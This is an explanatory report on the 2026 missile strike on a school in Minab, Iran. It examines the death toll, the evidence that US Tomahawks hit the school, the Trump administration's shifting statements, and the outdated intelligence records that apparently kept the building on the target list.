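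That day Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, shared an aerial photograph of the cemetery, about eight kilometres from the school. It showed excavators digging rows of small graves inside rectangles marked in white chalk. Many people doubted that the photograph was real, and AI chatbots added to the doubt by wrongly attributing it to other disasters. Fact-checkers later confirmed that it showed Minab.

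There were some grounds for suspicion. Eikdar reported that Fars and Tasnim, two news agencies close to the IRGC, had used AI-generated pictures in their first-day coverage. It accepted that the photographs of the graves did not look AI-generated, but said they showed far fewer than 100 graves. The funeral pictures showed only about 50 coffins, and pictures from what looked like a morgue showed about 40 bodies.

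The questions Eikdar asked on 5 March were reasonable at the time, but photographs like these cannot establish a death toll. They show only part of a site at one moment, and Araghchi's picture appears to show at least 100 graves. Some families also buried their children elsewhere. Ten-year-old Mohammad Mehdi Jangichi, for example, is buried in a park opposite his parents' home. The names Airwars collected are much better evidence and support a toll of about 155.

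### Why Iran still uses 168

Iran's football team arrived at the World Cup in June wearing golden pins that read "#168", and the delegation negotiating with the United States called itself "Minab 168". In September, five months after the prosecutor's correction, Press TV's *Minab’s school bell rings through grief* (2026) described 168 empty desks and "168 martyred children".

Officials have not explained why they kept using 168 after the prosecutor revised the toll. The most likely reason is that 168 was the official toll at the time of the funeral, when the world was paying most attention, and had become a hashtag and a symbol before the revision. Officials did not hide the correction, since state television broadcast the new breakdown. As a count of children, 168 is wrong by 48, and it omits the adults who died, including the 26 women who worked at the school.

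## How do we know whose missiles hit the school?

The missiles were almost certainly American. The damage fits a guided attack on the whole compound, at least one of the missiles was a Tomahawk, and US forces were attacking that part of Iran. American officials also privately told reporters that US military investigators had reached the same conclusion. But the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. No published footage is known to show the missile that hit the school clearly enough to identify it, so the case depends on how well the other evidence fits together.

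### The damage from above

The first reports from Minab described one bombed school, which could have meant that one missile had gone astray. On 4 March, NPR reported in *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) that pictures from the satellite company Planet also showed blast damage to the clinic and other buildings near the school.

Three outside experts agreed with that reading. Corey Scher, of the Conflict Ecology Laboratory at Oregon State University, said the strike points looked like "pretty clean detonation centroids", meaning that each patch of damage had a clear centre where a warhead had exploded. Scher's colleague Jamon Van Den Hoek also thought they were detonation sites. Jeffrey Lewis, a satellite imagery specialist and professor at Middlebury College, saw "very precise targeting" that had hit almost every building in the compound.

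Human Rights Watch had a much sharper image, also from 4 March. In five buildings, including the school and the clinic, the damage fitted a large munition that went through the roof before it exploded. Four more buildings were completely destroyed, and another two had burned, probably after direct hits. Some entry holes were still visible and were fairly small and round.

A missile whose guidance or engine fails comes down more or less at random. It might hit one building by chance, but repeated failures would not put munitions through the roofs of several separate buildings in one compound. Human Rights Watch therefore concluded that the attackers had used highly accurate guided weapons against many individual targets.

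The same reasoning makes it less likely that an American missile meant for the base missed and hit the school, since the school had the same kind of damage as the buildings around it. In September, according to AP, the UN fact-finding mission also rejected that explanation, finding that the school building was "the intended point of impact" and that neither an errant missile nor the attack on the base next door explained the damage. This means that someone had given a missile that building's position, but they may not have known it was a school. Lewis thought an error more likely than a deliberate attack on a school.

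Satellite images cannot show who fired. Israel also has guided weapons and was bombing Iran that morning.

### The missile in the video

On 8 March the semi-official Iranian news agency Mehr posted a video of a missile coming down on a building inside the compound. The video lasts seven seconds, according to OPB's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026). Bellingcat was the first to work out where it was filmed, and the Associated Press also matched it to a site near the school. NPR (2026) traced the camera to a housing development under construction across the street.

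AI-generated videos of the war were already spreading online, so NPR also considered whether this one was fake. It judged the video authentic, partly because details such as the sign at the clinic's entrance matched the real place. Fake videos rarely show a specific location unless it is famous, and many get the physics of an explosion wrong.

Trevor Ball, a researcher at Bellingcat, identified the missile as a Tomahawk, a long-range American cruise missile launched from ships and submarines. Amnesty International said it was very likely a Tomahawk, based on its distinctive wings and large squared fins. Lewis said the missile looked consistent with a Tomahawk, but that the video was too poor to identify it precisely from the picture alone.

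Very few countries operate Tomahawks, and the United States was the only one of them using the missile in this war, according to N.R. Jenzen-Jones in NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). Jenzen-Jones directs Armament Research Services, a consultancy that analyses munitions for governments and charities. President Trump had suggested that Iran or another country might have fired the missile, but several military analysts told NPR that no Iranian missile resembled the one in the video. Jenzen-Jones ruled out the Soumar, an Iranian cruise missile that some people online had proposed.

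On 2 March General Dan Caine, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, confirmed that the US Navy had fired Tomahawk missiles in southern Iran on 28 February.

However, the missile in the video did not hit the school. It probably hit the clinic, about 200 metres away, according to the BBC's *US missile hit military base near Iran school, video analysis shows*, and smoke was already rising from the school's end of the compound. OPB inferred from the smoke that the missile arrived shortly after the one that hit the school. The gap was probably much longer, because the video appears to be the clip that Bellingcat later placed in the second wave.

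The video is therefore strong evidence that the United States attacked the compound that afternoon. It is evidence about who hit the school only if the same country also carried out the morning wave. That is a reasonable assumption, since both waves hit the same small group of buildings very accurately, but the video alone cannot confirm it.

### The fragments

On 9 March Iran's state broadcaster published photographs of missile parts on a table in front of the ruined building. It described the parts as the remains of an American missile "that landed on the children of Minab School".

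The New York Times compared the missile fragments from Minab with wreckage from Tomahawk attacks in earlier conflicts. Two of the matches were with parts from Yemen, a component made by Globe Motors and a circuit board, according to the Open Source Munitions Portal's *Fragments of U.S.-Made Missile Seen in Photos Taken by Iran*. The portal, a database of weapon fragments from war zones, had photographs of both Yemen parts. Another part from Minab, a satellite antenna, carried the name of Ball Aerospace, a manufacturer in Colorado. Munitions experts who reviewed pictures of the fragments for NBC News and CNN also found them consistent with a Tomahawk, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike.

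The parts can be identified with little doubt, but where they landed is much less certain. Somebody had collected them and laid them out before they were photographed, and only the state broadcaster has said where they came from. A piece of the missile that hit the clinic would look the same as a piece of one that hit the school. Iranian officials could also have brought the parts from another town, since the US Navy fired Tomahawks at other places in southern Iran that day. There is no sign that they did, and they had little need to if Tomahawks had hit the compound next door.

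Amnesty accepted that the fragments would strengthen the evidence of a Tomahawk strike on the compound, but said it could not verify that a similar missile had hit the school.

### Who was attacking southern Iran?

The United States and Israel had divided their targets by region, and US forces were responsible for the south. American strikes also hit the naval base at Bandar Abbas, about 80 kilometres west of Minab, and sites at Konarak, about 400 kilometres to the south-east. Lewis told NPR in the first days that a strike was "much more likely" to be American the further south and east it was, because of the location and the types of weapon the two countries used.

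At a briefing on 4 March, Caine said the strike group of the American aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln was putting pressure on the south-eastern coast and wearing down Iran's naval forces "all along the strait". Human Rights Watch noted that he pointed to an area of a map that included Minab as he spoke.

This map showed American and Israeli strikes together over the first 100 hours of the war, according to Amnesty. A mark at Minab therefore shows that one of the two countries hit something there, but not which one. That makes the map weaker evidence than an American admission of a strike on the town, which is how some accounts treat it. Caine's statement is better evidence, because he was talking about American forces and an IRGC naval base is the kind of target he described.

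Israel denied involvement from the start, though its military did so cautiously. Nadav Shoshani, a spokesman for the Israeli military, told NPR on 2 March that the military was "not aware at the moment" of any Israeli operation in the area, and that he did not know who was responsible. The military gave Human Rights Watch a similar answer the next day, after what it called an initial examination, and said it was still looking into the incident. An Israeli government source was firmer, telling CBS News that Israel was not behind the attack and that its forces had not been operating near the school.

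Israel had an interest in denying the strike, and the phrase "not aware at the moment" left room for a later correction. But Israel is not known to have issued one, and the denial fits the division of targets.

The UN mission also held the United States responsible for an attack the same day on a sports complex and homes in the southern town of Lamerd. CENTCOM had said in March that US forces launched no strikes into Lamerd that day, Geo News reported. It is not known to have said the same about Minab, where its officers replied that they were investigating. Silence during an investigation doesn't amount to an admission, but a military that keeps records of its launches could have ruled itself out fairly quickly if it had fired nothing at the town.

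The location makes the United States the more likely attacker, and the Tomahawk makes that conclusion much stronger. Israel could still have carried out the strike, because allies can cross an agreed line and Israeli aircraft were operating over much of Iran.

### What American officials told reporters

On 5 March, three days before the Mehr video appeared, Reuters reported that Defense Department investigators believed US forces were likely responsible. It cited two US officials and said the investigators had not reached a final conclusion.

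On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that the US military's investigation had made a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible and that a Tomahawk had hit the school. The newspaper's sources, US officials and other people familiar with the findings, attributed the strike to a targeting mistake made during an attack on the base. Their account deals directly with the school, which the video and the fragments cannot do.

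The newspaper's own visual investigation supported part of the account. Its reporters concluded from satellite images, social media posts and verified videos that a precision strike had severely damaged the school around the same time as the attacks on the base.

A US official who was not authorised to speak publicly told NPR that the military had opened a formal investigation after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault. The official said investigators planned to interview everyone involved, from the planners and commanders to the people who carried out the strike, and expected the work to take months.

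The White House did not deny the finding in its replies. Its press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, told The New York Times only that the investigation was still going on.

The three news organisations were probably describing the same early assessment, or successive stages of it. Their reports are good evidence that the assessment existed, but they should not count as three separate findings. Readers also cannot check what anonymous officials say, and its conclusions were preliminary.

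There are still good reasons to believe them. The investigators could see launch records and target lists that nobody outside the government has seen. The officials were also contradicting their own president, who had blamed Iran on 7 March, and some cited his claim as a reason for staying anonymous. It is hard to see why several officials would falsely blame their own country for killing schoolchildren. An official might leak a false story to move the blame from one agency to another, so their claims about who made the mistake deserve more caution.

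### Could a failed Iranian missile have hit the school?

Soon after the strike, Israeli accounts and supporters of Iran's former monarchy spread the claim that an IRGC air-defence missile had failed and fallen on the school. This was conceivable, because the IRGC had mistakenly shot down a Ukrainian airliner outside Tehran in January 2020, and Iran had denied it for three days.

The evidence offered for the claim was false. Photographs shared as proof of the misfire came from Zanjan, a city in north-western Iran more than 1,000 kilometres from Minab. The IRGC had not admitted destroying the school by accident, although users of the social media site X wrote that it had. Iranian officials blamed the United States and Israel from the first day. New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* also rejected the misfire claim. It was written by a journalist who has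 reported on Iran from open sources for The Washington Post and The New York Times.

False evidence for the misfire claim doesn't prove the claim wrong, but the damage on the ground also counts against it. One failed missile would normally leave one area of damage, and Bellingcat counted ten or more impacts in the first wave alone. A series of misfires is not a believable explanation either, because the impacts hit separate buildings in one naval compound.

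In a more careful version of the theory, the United States attacked the base and a stray Iranian missile hit the school at the same moment. This is harder to rule out from the number of explosions, because air defences fire during air raids. But the missile would have had to fall on the school within seconds of the American ones, go through its roof as they went through others, and bring down half of a two-storey building. If two missiles hit the school, as the UN mission found, this would have had to happen twice. No published photograph or fragment is known to point to an Iranian missile at the site. If the theory were true, the American investigators would also have wrongly blamed their own forces.

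### How strong is the case?

Public evidence shows that guided missiles hit the school and the base in the same morning attack, and that an American missile hit the same compound that day. It leaves a narrow gap, because it does not show a Tomahawk hitting the school. The preliminary American findings fill that gap, and they are consistent with the location of the strike and Israel's denial.

If Israel hit the school, it would have had to attack a naval compound in the American zone without acknowledging it, a few hours before the United States attacked the same compound. American investigators would also have had to mistake the Israeli strike for an American one. This is possible in principle, but there is no evidence for it.

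By the summer, careful news organisations were attributing the strike to the US without qualification. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026), an Associated Press report, stated American responsibility as fact in its headline and described only the full story as unknown. The UN mission's wording in September, "reasonable grounds to believe", is more cautious because it is the usual standard for such inquiries, which is lower than the proof a criminal court needs. The mission had asked the US government in June for information and meetings with officials, but AP reported that it received no answer.

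A published American report is therefore unlikely to change the conclusion about whose missiles hit the school. It could replace inference with records of which ship or submarine fired, when, and at which coordinates. Those coordinates would show whether planners had listed the school as a separate target and how many missiles they assigned to it. The impact times might settle whether two missiles hit the school and how much time passed between them. If the report included the military's damage assessment after the first wave, it would show what commanders knew about the school before they fired the second wave.

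## What did the Trump administration say about who was responsible?

The United States has not formally accepted responsibility for the strike. President Trump blamed Iran on 7 March and said two days later that he did not know enough about it. In June he first suggested that the strike was a mistake, then said he did not think the United States had done it. Other officials mostly said that the military was investigating and that American forces never target civilians.

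The second answer does not establish whose missile it was. A military that never aims at civilians can still hit a school by mistake, and the US military's preliminary inquiry reportedly found that US forces had hit this one by mistake.

### The first week

CENTCOM responded first. On 1 March its spokesman, Captain Tim Hawkins, said it was "aware of reports concerning civilian harm" and was looking into them. He did not say whether US forces had attacked Minab.

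Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on 2 March that US forces "would not deliberately target a school", according to Reuters' *US says it wouldn't deliberately target a school* (2026). He said the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, would be investigating "if that was our strike".

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also told reporters on 4 March, "All I can say is that we're investigating that," and added that the United States never targets civilian sites, according to the Washington Examiner's *'No stupid rules of engagement' for US*. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, was more combative that week. She suggested that reports of the death toll were "propaganda" that journalists had "fallen for", according to an article carried by the news app Newswav. More than 150 people had died, though the official toll at the time, 168, turned out to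 be about 12 too high.

On 5 March Reuters reported that military investigators thought US forces were likely responsible. Leavitt's deputy, Anna Kelly, replied the next day that there were "no conclusions at this time" and that it was "irresponsible and false" to claim otherwise, according to ABC News (2026). Her statement did not contradict the Reuters story, though it sounded like a denial. Reuters had also reported that the investigators had no final conclusion, and its sources said new evidence might still clear the United States.

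A week after Kelly spoke, Hawkins said the military had finished its initial review on the day of Kelly's remarks, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Hegseth vows thorough probe of school strike that Trump blamed on Iran*.

### "Done by Iran"

On 7 March, the day after the military finished the review, a reporter on Air Force One asked Trump whether the United States had bombed the school. Trump said no. He said that in his opinion the bombing "was done by Iran", and that Iran's munitions had "no accuracy whatsoever". FactCheck.org printed the exchange in *Without Providing Evidence, Trump Pins School Bombing on Iran* (2026).

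A reporter asked Hegseth, who was standing near Trump, whether the president's claim was true. Hegseth replied, "We're certainly investigating," and then said that "the only side that targets civilians is Iran".

The public evidence already counted against Trump's explanation. Satellite images had shown precise hits on several buildings, and General Caine had said on 4 March that the first American strikes concentrated on southern Iran. But nobody had yet published a picture of a missile at Minab. On 7 March Trump could reasonably have said that the case against the United States was unproven, but blaming Iran required separate evidence.

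When reporters for the fact-checking site PolitiFact asked the White House for evidence that Iran was responsible, a spokesperson offered none and referred them to Trump's later comments about Tomahawks (Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero, 2026, *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls' school*).

### Did Iran have Tomahawks?

On 9 March, the day after the Mehr news agency posted a video of a Tomahawk hitting the compound, a reporter at a press conference in Miami asked Trump whether the United States would accept any responsibility. Trump said he had not seen the footage. He called the Tomahawk "very generic" and said that other countries buy and use it and that Iran "also has some Tomahawks".

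Other countries do buy Tomahawk missiles. Mark Cancian, a senior adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, named Britain, Australia, Japan and the Netherlands. None of the four was fighting Iran. The US State Department had approved the Japanese and Dutch sales only in 2023 and 2025, according to FactCheck.org.

No evidence supports the claim that Iran has Tomahawks. Cancian said Iran has "lots of missiles of different kinds" but no Tomahawks, and Jeffrey Lewis of Middlebury College agreed. Jacobson (2026) rated the claim false for PolitiFact in *Trump says Iran has Tomahawks*. PBS republished that article as *Fact-checking Trump's claim that Iran has Tomahawk missiles*, so the two are a single fact-check. CNN's Daniel Dale separately reached the same conclusion in *Fact check*, adding that Tomahawks are subject to strict export controls, which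 makes "generic" a poor description.

The new claim also undermined Trump's argument on 7 March that Iran was to blame because its weapons were inaccurate. A Tomahawk is a precision missile, so if Iran had obtained one and fired it at Minab, poor accuracy would not explain why it hit a school.

Two days after Trump blamed Iran, a second reporter pointed out that he was the only person in his government doing so and asked why. "Because I just don't know enough about it," Trump said. He said he had been told that the strike was under investigation, and added that "whatever the report shows, I'm willing to live with that report".

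Later that week Trump boasted in a radio interview that the United States had Tomahawks and other weapons "that nobody's been able to produce". The Daily Beast presented this as a contradiction of his claim about Iran. The boast contradicts his use of the word "generic", but not necessarily his claim about Iran, because a country can own a missile it cannot make.

### Hegseth's claim about schools

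At a Pentagon briefing on 10 March, Hegseth said that Iran's leaders "fire missiles from schools and hospitals". When the Washington Post asked about this, his office referred the newspaper back to the briefing.

Hegseth did not name the Minab school in the remarks the newspaper quoted, and Iranian forces may have used other schools in this way. But he spoke ten days after missiles destroyed the Minab school, and listeners could easily have taken his words as an excuse for the strike. No public evidence supports such an excuse, and Human Rights Watch had found no sign that anyone used the building for military purposes.

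Hegseth also dismissed the outside investigations that day. "Open source is not the place to determine what did or did not happen," he said, referring to material anyone can obtain, such as commercial satellite images and videos posted online. Such material could not show which missile hit the school, but the Pentagon had the launch records that could settle the matter and published none of them.

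### The promise of an investigation

On 11 March The New York Times reported the preliminary finding that the United States was responsible. Asked about the article as he left the White House, Trump said, "I don't know about that." The day before, Leavitt had repeated that Trump would accept the inquiry's findings. According to the newspaper, officials who had seen the evidence of American responsibility were uneasy about Trump's attempts to avoid blame, which had already complicated the inquiry.

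Two days later a reporter asked Hegseth about the finding and whether the strike had been intentional. The transcript in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026) shows that he first said the Pentagon would not let news reports "force our hand". He announced a full command investigation, led by a general from outside CENTCOM, which would "take as long as necessary". According to an article reposted on longform.social, he also said that only one side in the conflict "literally never targets civilians".

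The military would have had little reason to investigate its own conduct further if the initial review had found that no American missile hit the school, though the longer investigation was not an admission. The Spokesman-Review suggested that the Pentagon chose a general from outside CENTCOM to protect the inquiry from senior officers who might share the blame.

Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, offered a partial defence in May, telling Congress that the school was on an active cruise missile base. That claim would help explain why American forces attacked the site, but it would make little sense as a defence if Iran had fired the missile.

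### "Mistakes are made"

Trump came closest to an admission on 17 June, less than four months after the strike, at the G7 summit in Evian-les-Bains, France. When a journalist asked whether anyone would be held accountable for the school, Trump called it "a strange question to be asked at this date" because the strike was "a long time ago", according to Common Dreams' *'Mistakes Are Made'*. He then said, "Nobody did that on purpose. Mistakes are made. War is nasty." He added that the strike was still under investigation and referred the question to Hegseth.

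Trump did not say whose mistake it was. His words are most naturally read as meaning that American forces had made a mistake, because he was answering a question about American accountability, but they could also describe an Iranian missile that went astray. Reuters (2026) noted that the Pentagon had still not acknowledged even preliminary findings.

He withdrew even that within about ten days. In late June he said he had not read the Pentagon's report and had seen nothing to make him believe the United States was responsible, the Associated Press reported. He said "I don't think it was us" and doubted that anyone would ever establish whose fault it was, because "there were missiles flying all over the place".

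By then the evidence against that view was much stronger than on 7 March. Investigators and journalists had published the video of the Tomahawk, photographs of the fragments and the preliminary military findings. Trump had promised to accept the report, but he said he had not read it.

### What did the military know in March?

An anonymous US official told the Associated Press that the military knew almost immediately that it had attacked the area. The official said the military had evidence early on of a strike on the school's site, but needed time to verify Iran's claim that the building was a school and to open a formal investigation.

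This account does not show that commanders knew within hours that they had destroyed a school. The military could quickly match its target list and launch records to a place in Minab, but those records would not have revealed the mistake if they listed the building as a military target, as the preliminary inquiry reportedly found. To discover the mistake, someone had to compare the records with newer images or with the news from Iran.

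That comparison does not seem to have taken long. One of CNN's sources said officials "knew within days" how the mistake had happened, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. "It was obviously old info," the source said. This source is also anonymous, but the claim fits the dates. Reuters reported the investigators' view on 5 March, and the initial review ended on 6 March.

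If these officials are right, most of the statements in early March were literally true but left out the most important fact, that American forces had attacked the area. CENTCOM was looking into the reports, as Hawkins said on 1 March, but it also knew about the attack. Hegseth was right on 4 March that the military was investigating, but he could have added that American forces had struck the compound next door. Rubio's "if that was our strike" is harder to judge, because the military may not have told the State Department what it knew.

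Early reports from a war are often wrong, and an official who comments before an inquiry has finished can influence its witnesses. Those risks could justify withholding a conclusion about the school, but they are a weaker reason for refusing to confirm an attack on a military base, especially as Caine had openly described the American campaign in the south.

Trump made his 7 March claim after military investigators had finished their first review, and it contradicted what they reportedly believed by then.

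### Who told the president what?

It is not publicly known whether Trump had heard the result of the initial review before he blamed Iran.

The Guardian reported a third possibility, that the CIA had misinformed Trump. Its two sources said CIA officials told him that the missile in a video did not look like a Tomahawk. Within 24 hours the agency had watched more videos and realised it was a Tomahawk. The Guardian could not establish when Trump learned of the correction.

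The New Republic's *Trump Thought Iran Struck School Based on Report CIA Said Was Wrong* explained Trump's 7 March claim this way. The dates make that doubtful, because Mehr did not post its video until 8 March. The explanation holds only if the CIA had obtained the footage earlier or was looking at a different video.

The briefing does not explain his remarks of 9 March very well either. If the CIA had just told him that the missile was not a Tomahawk, he could have said so when the reporter called it one. Instead, he argued that other countries had Tomahawks. He may already have been briefed by then, or he may have been improvising. A dated record of his briefings would show which, but the White House has not released one.

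### The official position since the summer

Hegseth said in late June that the Pentagon would release its report "when the appropriate time is right". As of 9 November, the Pentagon had neither released the report nor formally accepted responsibility, and it still said that its investigation was continuing. There is no sign that this had changed by early December.

Members of Congress repeatedly asked whether US forces were responsible, but the Pentagon's replies did not answer the question, according to a BBC investigation cited by The Jerusalem Post. Officials who briefed the members also said they could not comment while the strike was under investigation.

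The Pentagon moved much faster after an American missile killed 10 civilians in Kabul in August 2021, accepting responsibility and giving details of the operation in less than a month. More than nine months after the Minab strike, Trump's "I don't think it was us" remains his last known statement on who was responsible.

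## Why was a school on the US target list?

The school was probably on the list because US military records still showed its building as part of the naval base, which it had been until 2015 or 2016. An analyst reportedly noticed the change in 2019, but the analyst's note never reached the official target database. In 2026 commanders reportedly approved strikes despite warnings that much of their information about Iran was out of date. No public evidence shows that anyone who approved the attack knew the building was a school.

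Nearly all of this comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may have wanted to shift the blame. They describe different failures, but their accounts are mostly compatible.

### How a building becomes a target

The United States has spent decades preparing target lists for a possible war with Iran. The military calls a site that planners choose in advance a "deliberate target", whether or not they know who is in the building. The compound in Minab would have been a deliberate target, according to the former military leaders interviewed for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

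Each site in the DIA's database has a "basic encyclopedia" number, and one agency is responsible for keeping its entry up to date. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that the agency responsible for the school's entry was probably either the DIA or CENTCOM's intelligence staff.

CENTCOM officers turn the entry into coordinates when they plan an attack. According to The New York Times, they are responsible for checking what the DIA sends them. If the data is old, intelligence officers should update it with material from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies and studies satellite images.

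The coordinates go into a target package, a file that describes the target and how to attack it. The military also keeps a no-strike list of protected sites in other countries, such as hospitals, schools, churches and mosques (Madhani, Frankel and colleagues, 2026, *Clarification*). An optional check called target vetting tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation.

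The table shows roughly how these steps fit together.

| Step | What happens | What could have revealed the school |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence record | Analysts describe the site and update its entry | An update at any time after the wall went up |
| Coordinates | CENTCOM officers fix the point to hit | A recent satellite image of that point |
| Target package | Planners describe the target and how to attack it | An internet search |
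| No-strike check | Staff compare the target with the list of protected sites | An entry for the school, if the list had one |
| Target vetting (optional) | Analysts test the underlying intelligence | New images or other recent evidence |
| Legal review | Lawyers consider whether an attack would be lawful | Very little, unless the file mentioned a school |
| Final review, 24 to 48 hours before | Reviewers confirm that the target is legitimate | A comparison of old and new images |
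| Approval | A commander, usually a three-star officer, signs off | Questions about the age of the data |

Many of these checks depend on the original entry. A lawyer given a file on a naval building will consider whether the United States may attack a naval building. Someone would most likely have discovered the school by looking at new images or a separate source, such as the no-strike list or the school's own website.

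Military experts told Albergotti that planners would have removed the building from the list if anyone had identified it as a school. A reviewer who noticed something odd in the last two days could have asked for a computer comparison of old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

### The outdated record

On 4 March, before officials mentioned outdated information, NPR suggested it as a possible cause on the basis of satellite images.

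A week later, people briefed on the military's preliminary findings gave the same explanation to several news organisations. The New York Times reported on 11 March that the DIA "target coding" CENTCOM received still labelled the building as a military target, and that CENTCOM officers used this data to create the coordinates. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* gave the same account, citing two sources. Reuters' *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026) also cited two sources, who said old data may have been to blame.

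At that stage, investigators did not know who had failed to check the data or whether the DIA had newer information that it had not passed on.

The Washington Post published a different version the same day. One person familiar with the strike said the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another said an arms depot in the same area was on the target list, but did not know whether the United States had hit the school by mistake or had wrongly believed it was the depot. A third said there was at first "some confusion on why it was on the target list".

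A "factory" label is consistent with The New York Times's account, because a military base can contain a factory or workshop. A workshop for furniture and household appliances stood elsewhere on the site, so the label may have belonged to that building, though nobody has reported such a mix-up.

If the account of an arms depot is right, planners may have made a different kind of error by attaching the depot's description to the school's coordinates. The missile would then have hit the wrong building even though it landed where they aimed it. But the person who mentioned the depot was unsure what had happened, and later reports describe an outdated record of the school building itself.

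The DIA may have neglected the record because Iran's navy was not one of its priorities. According to The New York Times, the agency had concentrated on China, North Korea and Iran's missiles. When Trump made the Iranian navy a main target of the war, CENTCOM had to attack many naval sites that analysts had not been watching closely.

The United States made a similar mistake in 1999, during the Kosovo war. The CIA gave the military the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency, partly because it relied on old maps. As a result, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had "suffered in recent years" because the staff had too much to do.

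### The analyst's note

US records classified the building as an Iranian naval facility, but it had become an elementary school. In late June the Los Angeles Times reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. By 28 June a Russian website had published a translation of a Wall Street Journal article about the analyst's note, *Обо всем знали* (2026).

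The Decoder explains that the note never reached commanders because the analyst's tool had no link to the official target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). The MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering information by hand. To make the correction, someone would have had to find the note in the analyst's tool and change the entry in the MIDB.

The DIA is replacing MIDB with a more automated system, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), but the change is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. Old entries were also a known problem. During American operations in Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

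Poor connections between databases only partly explain why the school was on the list, because officials reviewed the building several times and never updated its entry. The Democratic senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote to Hegseth on 24 July that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". Kaine cited public reporting on the 2019 concerns, so his letter does not independently confirm them. He asked what formal procedures analysts had for reporting doubts about a target, and what happened to the target afterwards.

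Old imagery does not fully explain the mistake. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the wall, the new gates, the football pitch and the coloured walls were visible. If the reported age is right, the military had an image of a school and a written entry that still described part of a base.

Reviewers could have missed this if they only checked that the base was still there. Someone who expects a barracks may also assume that a football pitch belongs to it. Albergotti similarly argues that, without older images for comparison, reviewers had little reason to doubt that the area was military.

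### The warnings in the databases

CNN reported on 7 July that commanders had bypassed warnings about old intelligence. The New Arab reported that the warnings were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. According to Common Dreams, CNN's three sources said senior officers received messages that the information behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted".

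Both MIDB and MARS displayed warnings that officers had to update the information on Iranian targets before using it, according to *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, 袁's (2026) summary of CNN's report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The warnings covered many targets, and the reports do not describe any that mentioned a school. Even so, an officer who followed the warnings would have had to look for newer information about the building.

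The analyst's note and the warnings were separate chances to catch the mistake. The analyst had identified the error, but the note was in a system that target planners did not use. The warnings in the planners' systems showed only that the entries were old.

One of CNN's sources also said that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site but that the finding never reached the database. The source may have been describing the 2019 note or a second finding that was missed.

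Two of the sources said commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency", because they were rushing to provide targets at the start of the war. Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* repeated their view that this directly contributed to the strike.

It is unclear whether CENTCOM also skipped the optional vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it would be unthinkable for strikes on the first day of a campaign. CENTCOM did review its targets before the war, but that review may have been less thorough. Either analysts vetted the school and missed a change that outside researchers found within days of the strike, or commanders approved a target with old data and without the one check designed to test it.

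### How much time did planners have?

American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The White House later counted more than 13,000 targets hit by American forces in 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

CNN's sources said senior Pentagon officials pressed junior officers to produce targets quickly in the last stage before the attack and for weeks afterwards. Analysts had time to update only the "high-tier" targets, such as missile launchers and aircraft, which can move and posed the most direct threat to American forces. When the war began, the information on many "low-tier" targets was still old, some of it by ten years. The school was reportedly one of these targets.

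Updating the mobile targets first made sense because their locations change quickly. But strikes on fixed buildings could be delayed, so commanders could have left the low-tier sites off the first day's list to give analysts time to check them. The public reports give no military reason for hitting the Minab compound, which was probably administrative, within two hours of the start of the war.

The Washington Post's sources also described an overloaded targeting process. One said planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks. That source did not know whether the school was one of them. A former senior defence official said they would have been surprised if the school was not already on a list. Three people familiar with the vetting process said older targets may not have been rechecked because the operation was so large and fast. Planners used Palantir's Maven Smart System to prioritise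 targets, which may have added to the speed.

The shortage of time explains why nobody corrected the record in February 2026, but not why it was still wrong at least nine years after the school got its own wall and gates.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI, is one of the few former officials to criticise the process under his own name. He told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said the targeting profession had been neglected and had declined over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs.

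### Cuts to civilian-protection staff

The Pentagon also had fewer people working to protect civilians. After a series of deadly strikes in Iraq and Afghanistan, Congress passed a law in 2019 ordering the Pentagon to reduce civilian casualties. The Biden administration then created the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme. Its teams helped commanders confirm that targets were military, drew up no-strike lists and warned when many civilians were nearby. They could also suggest smaller or more precise weapons.

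NPR reported that Hegseth cut these teams by 90%. A US official told NPR that CENTCOM had only one person left working on civilian casualties. The official also said that military commands were using their own budgets to pay analysts for work the Pentagon had once organised centrally.

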